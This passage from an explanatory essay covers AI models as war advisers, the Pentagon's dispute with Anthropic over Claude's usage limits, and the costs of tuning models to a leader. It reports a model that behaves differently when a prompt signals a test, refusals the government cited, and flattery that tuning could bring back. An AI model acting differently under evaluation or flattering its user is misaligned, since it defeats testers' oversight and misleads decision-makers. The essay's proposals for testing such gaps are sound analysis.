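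Surprising advice is also less valuable if a model's leaning can shift between tests and real use. Suppose a leader thinks there is an even chance that a war would be a mistake, and the model behaved in tests like the dove described earlier. If it still behaves like the dove in real use, its endorsement of the war should lower that chance to 4 percent. If it behaves like the hawk, its endorsement should lower the chance only to 34 percent. A leader who thinks the two behaviors are equally likely should lower it to 26 percent, as he would for a neutral adviser who is wrong 26 percent of the time, so he no longer gains anything from knowing that models can lean.

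A warning can lose its value in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rejected almost every war when the prompt mentioned a test of its values. Under those conditions, a leader would learn almost nothing about a particular war from the model's opposition to it.

Publishing a model's principles therefore helps a leader only if the model follows them in the situations he faces. Chupilkin recommends that testers compare the model's answers to questions that are obviously tests with its answers to questions that aren't. A ministry could do this by giving the model routine requests from the ministry's files, with the names and places changed, and varying one fact at a time. It would also have to vary the deadline, the language and the country asking, and repeat each question several times.

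### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government objects to some of the values that developers train into models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. His main target was diversity policy. Companies can meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing a model's instructions and evaluations, and the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

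In an AI strategy memo of January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department not to use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and to use models free of company policies that could limit lawful military uses. The department wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it supported all lawful national security uses of Claude but insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. It also said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had never affected a government mission.

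On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from the department's contracts. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and Central Command reportedly used Claude during the strikes. In March the department made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

The government argued that it couldn't rely on Claude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the government's evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain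 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's account, adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery.

The two courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down one designation | Upheld the other, by two votes to one |
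| Must the supplier have bad intentions? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The Washington ruling is the most relevant to developers' values. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no control over the model afterwards. Every developer trains its models, so the government could make a similar argument about another company's product. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

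The two exceptions concern what the military may do with Claude, not how Claude assesses a war when asked for advice. If Anthropic had dropped both, the model's trained leanings would have stayed the same. An open refusal is also easier for a leader to deal with than a slanted answer. An officer whose model won't answer knows to ask someone else, but one who receives a casualty estimate skewed toward caution may not notice the bias.

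### Who should set a model's values

The strongest argument for government control is that voters can remove a president but not a software company. Congress and the courts can limit what armies do, and a company that adds its own limits makes part of that decision without being elected. A commander also needs to know before a battle whether his tools will work. Anthropic accepts much of this. In March it wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that no private company should take part in them.

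The argument for developers' limits is partly technical. A developer has tested its model more than any customer and may know that the model fails at a task the customer wants to give it. A use can also be lawful only because the technology is new and no legislature has considered it. And a developer that can refuse the government has some of the independence that makes a minister's threat to resign informative in Malis's model.

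Neutrality can't settle the question, because a model that recommends anything about war must give some weight to deaths, and no choice of weight is neutral between a president who would accept 1,000 deaths and one who would accept 200. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios have no correct answers. The disclosure option in Trump's order is more useful here than neutrality, because a leader can allow for a leaning he knows about even if he dislikes it.

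Excluding a supplier may also affect the remaining suppliers' models. Analysts who see a colleague dismissed for an unwelcome finding learn to avoid such findings, and developers may learn a similar lesson from Anthropic's case. No public evidence shows that another company has changed its training because of it, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use this power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

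### The cost of tuning a model to its user

A government could try to close the gap by training a model to decide as the leader would. In cheap-talk theory, an adviser with exactly the leader's aims is ideal because it has no reason to hide anything. But the leader's past decisions, which the model would learn from, reflect his mistakes as well as his aims.

Suppose a leader approves a strike only if he expects it to kill fewer than 1,000 civilians, but he always expects half the true number. He will then approve strikes that kill almost 2,000, and a model trained on his record would learn that he accepts up to 2,000 deaths. If the model correctly estimates that a new strike would kill 1,500, it will recommend the strike, and the leader will agree because he expects 750. A model with a stricter limit would advise against the strike, and he might then check his estimate.

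Training on the leader's ratings of the model's answers would have a similar effect, and could also bring back flattery. Either way, the model's agreement would only weakly confirm his views, like agreement from an adviser he had chosen for thinking as he does.

The leader could instead tell the model the most civilian deaths he would accept and leave its estimates alone. If his limit is 1,000 and the model estimates 1,500, it should advise against the strike. But he would have to put that limit in writing, which few politicians would want to do.

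Jensen and colleagues suggested in 2025 that governments evaluate and tune models for particular institutions, for example using Air Force doctrine. An advantage of doctrine is that many people have read it and can notice when a model departs from it. It also changes more slowly than presidents do. A model tuned to one president might give the next one advice shaped by his predecessor's limits, and if the tuning was secret, the new president might not know.

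Tuning every model to the same leader or doctrine would also remove the disagreement that can expose a mistake. A government could keep at least one model that it hadn't tuned, preferably from a different developer, and ask it the same questions. That model would sometimes refuse or recommend less force than the leader wanted. The leader could still ask which fact or value had led to the different answer, and have someone check the fact.
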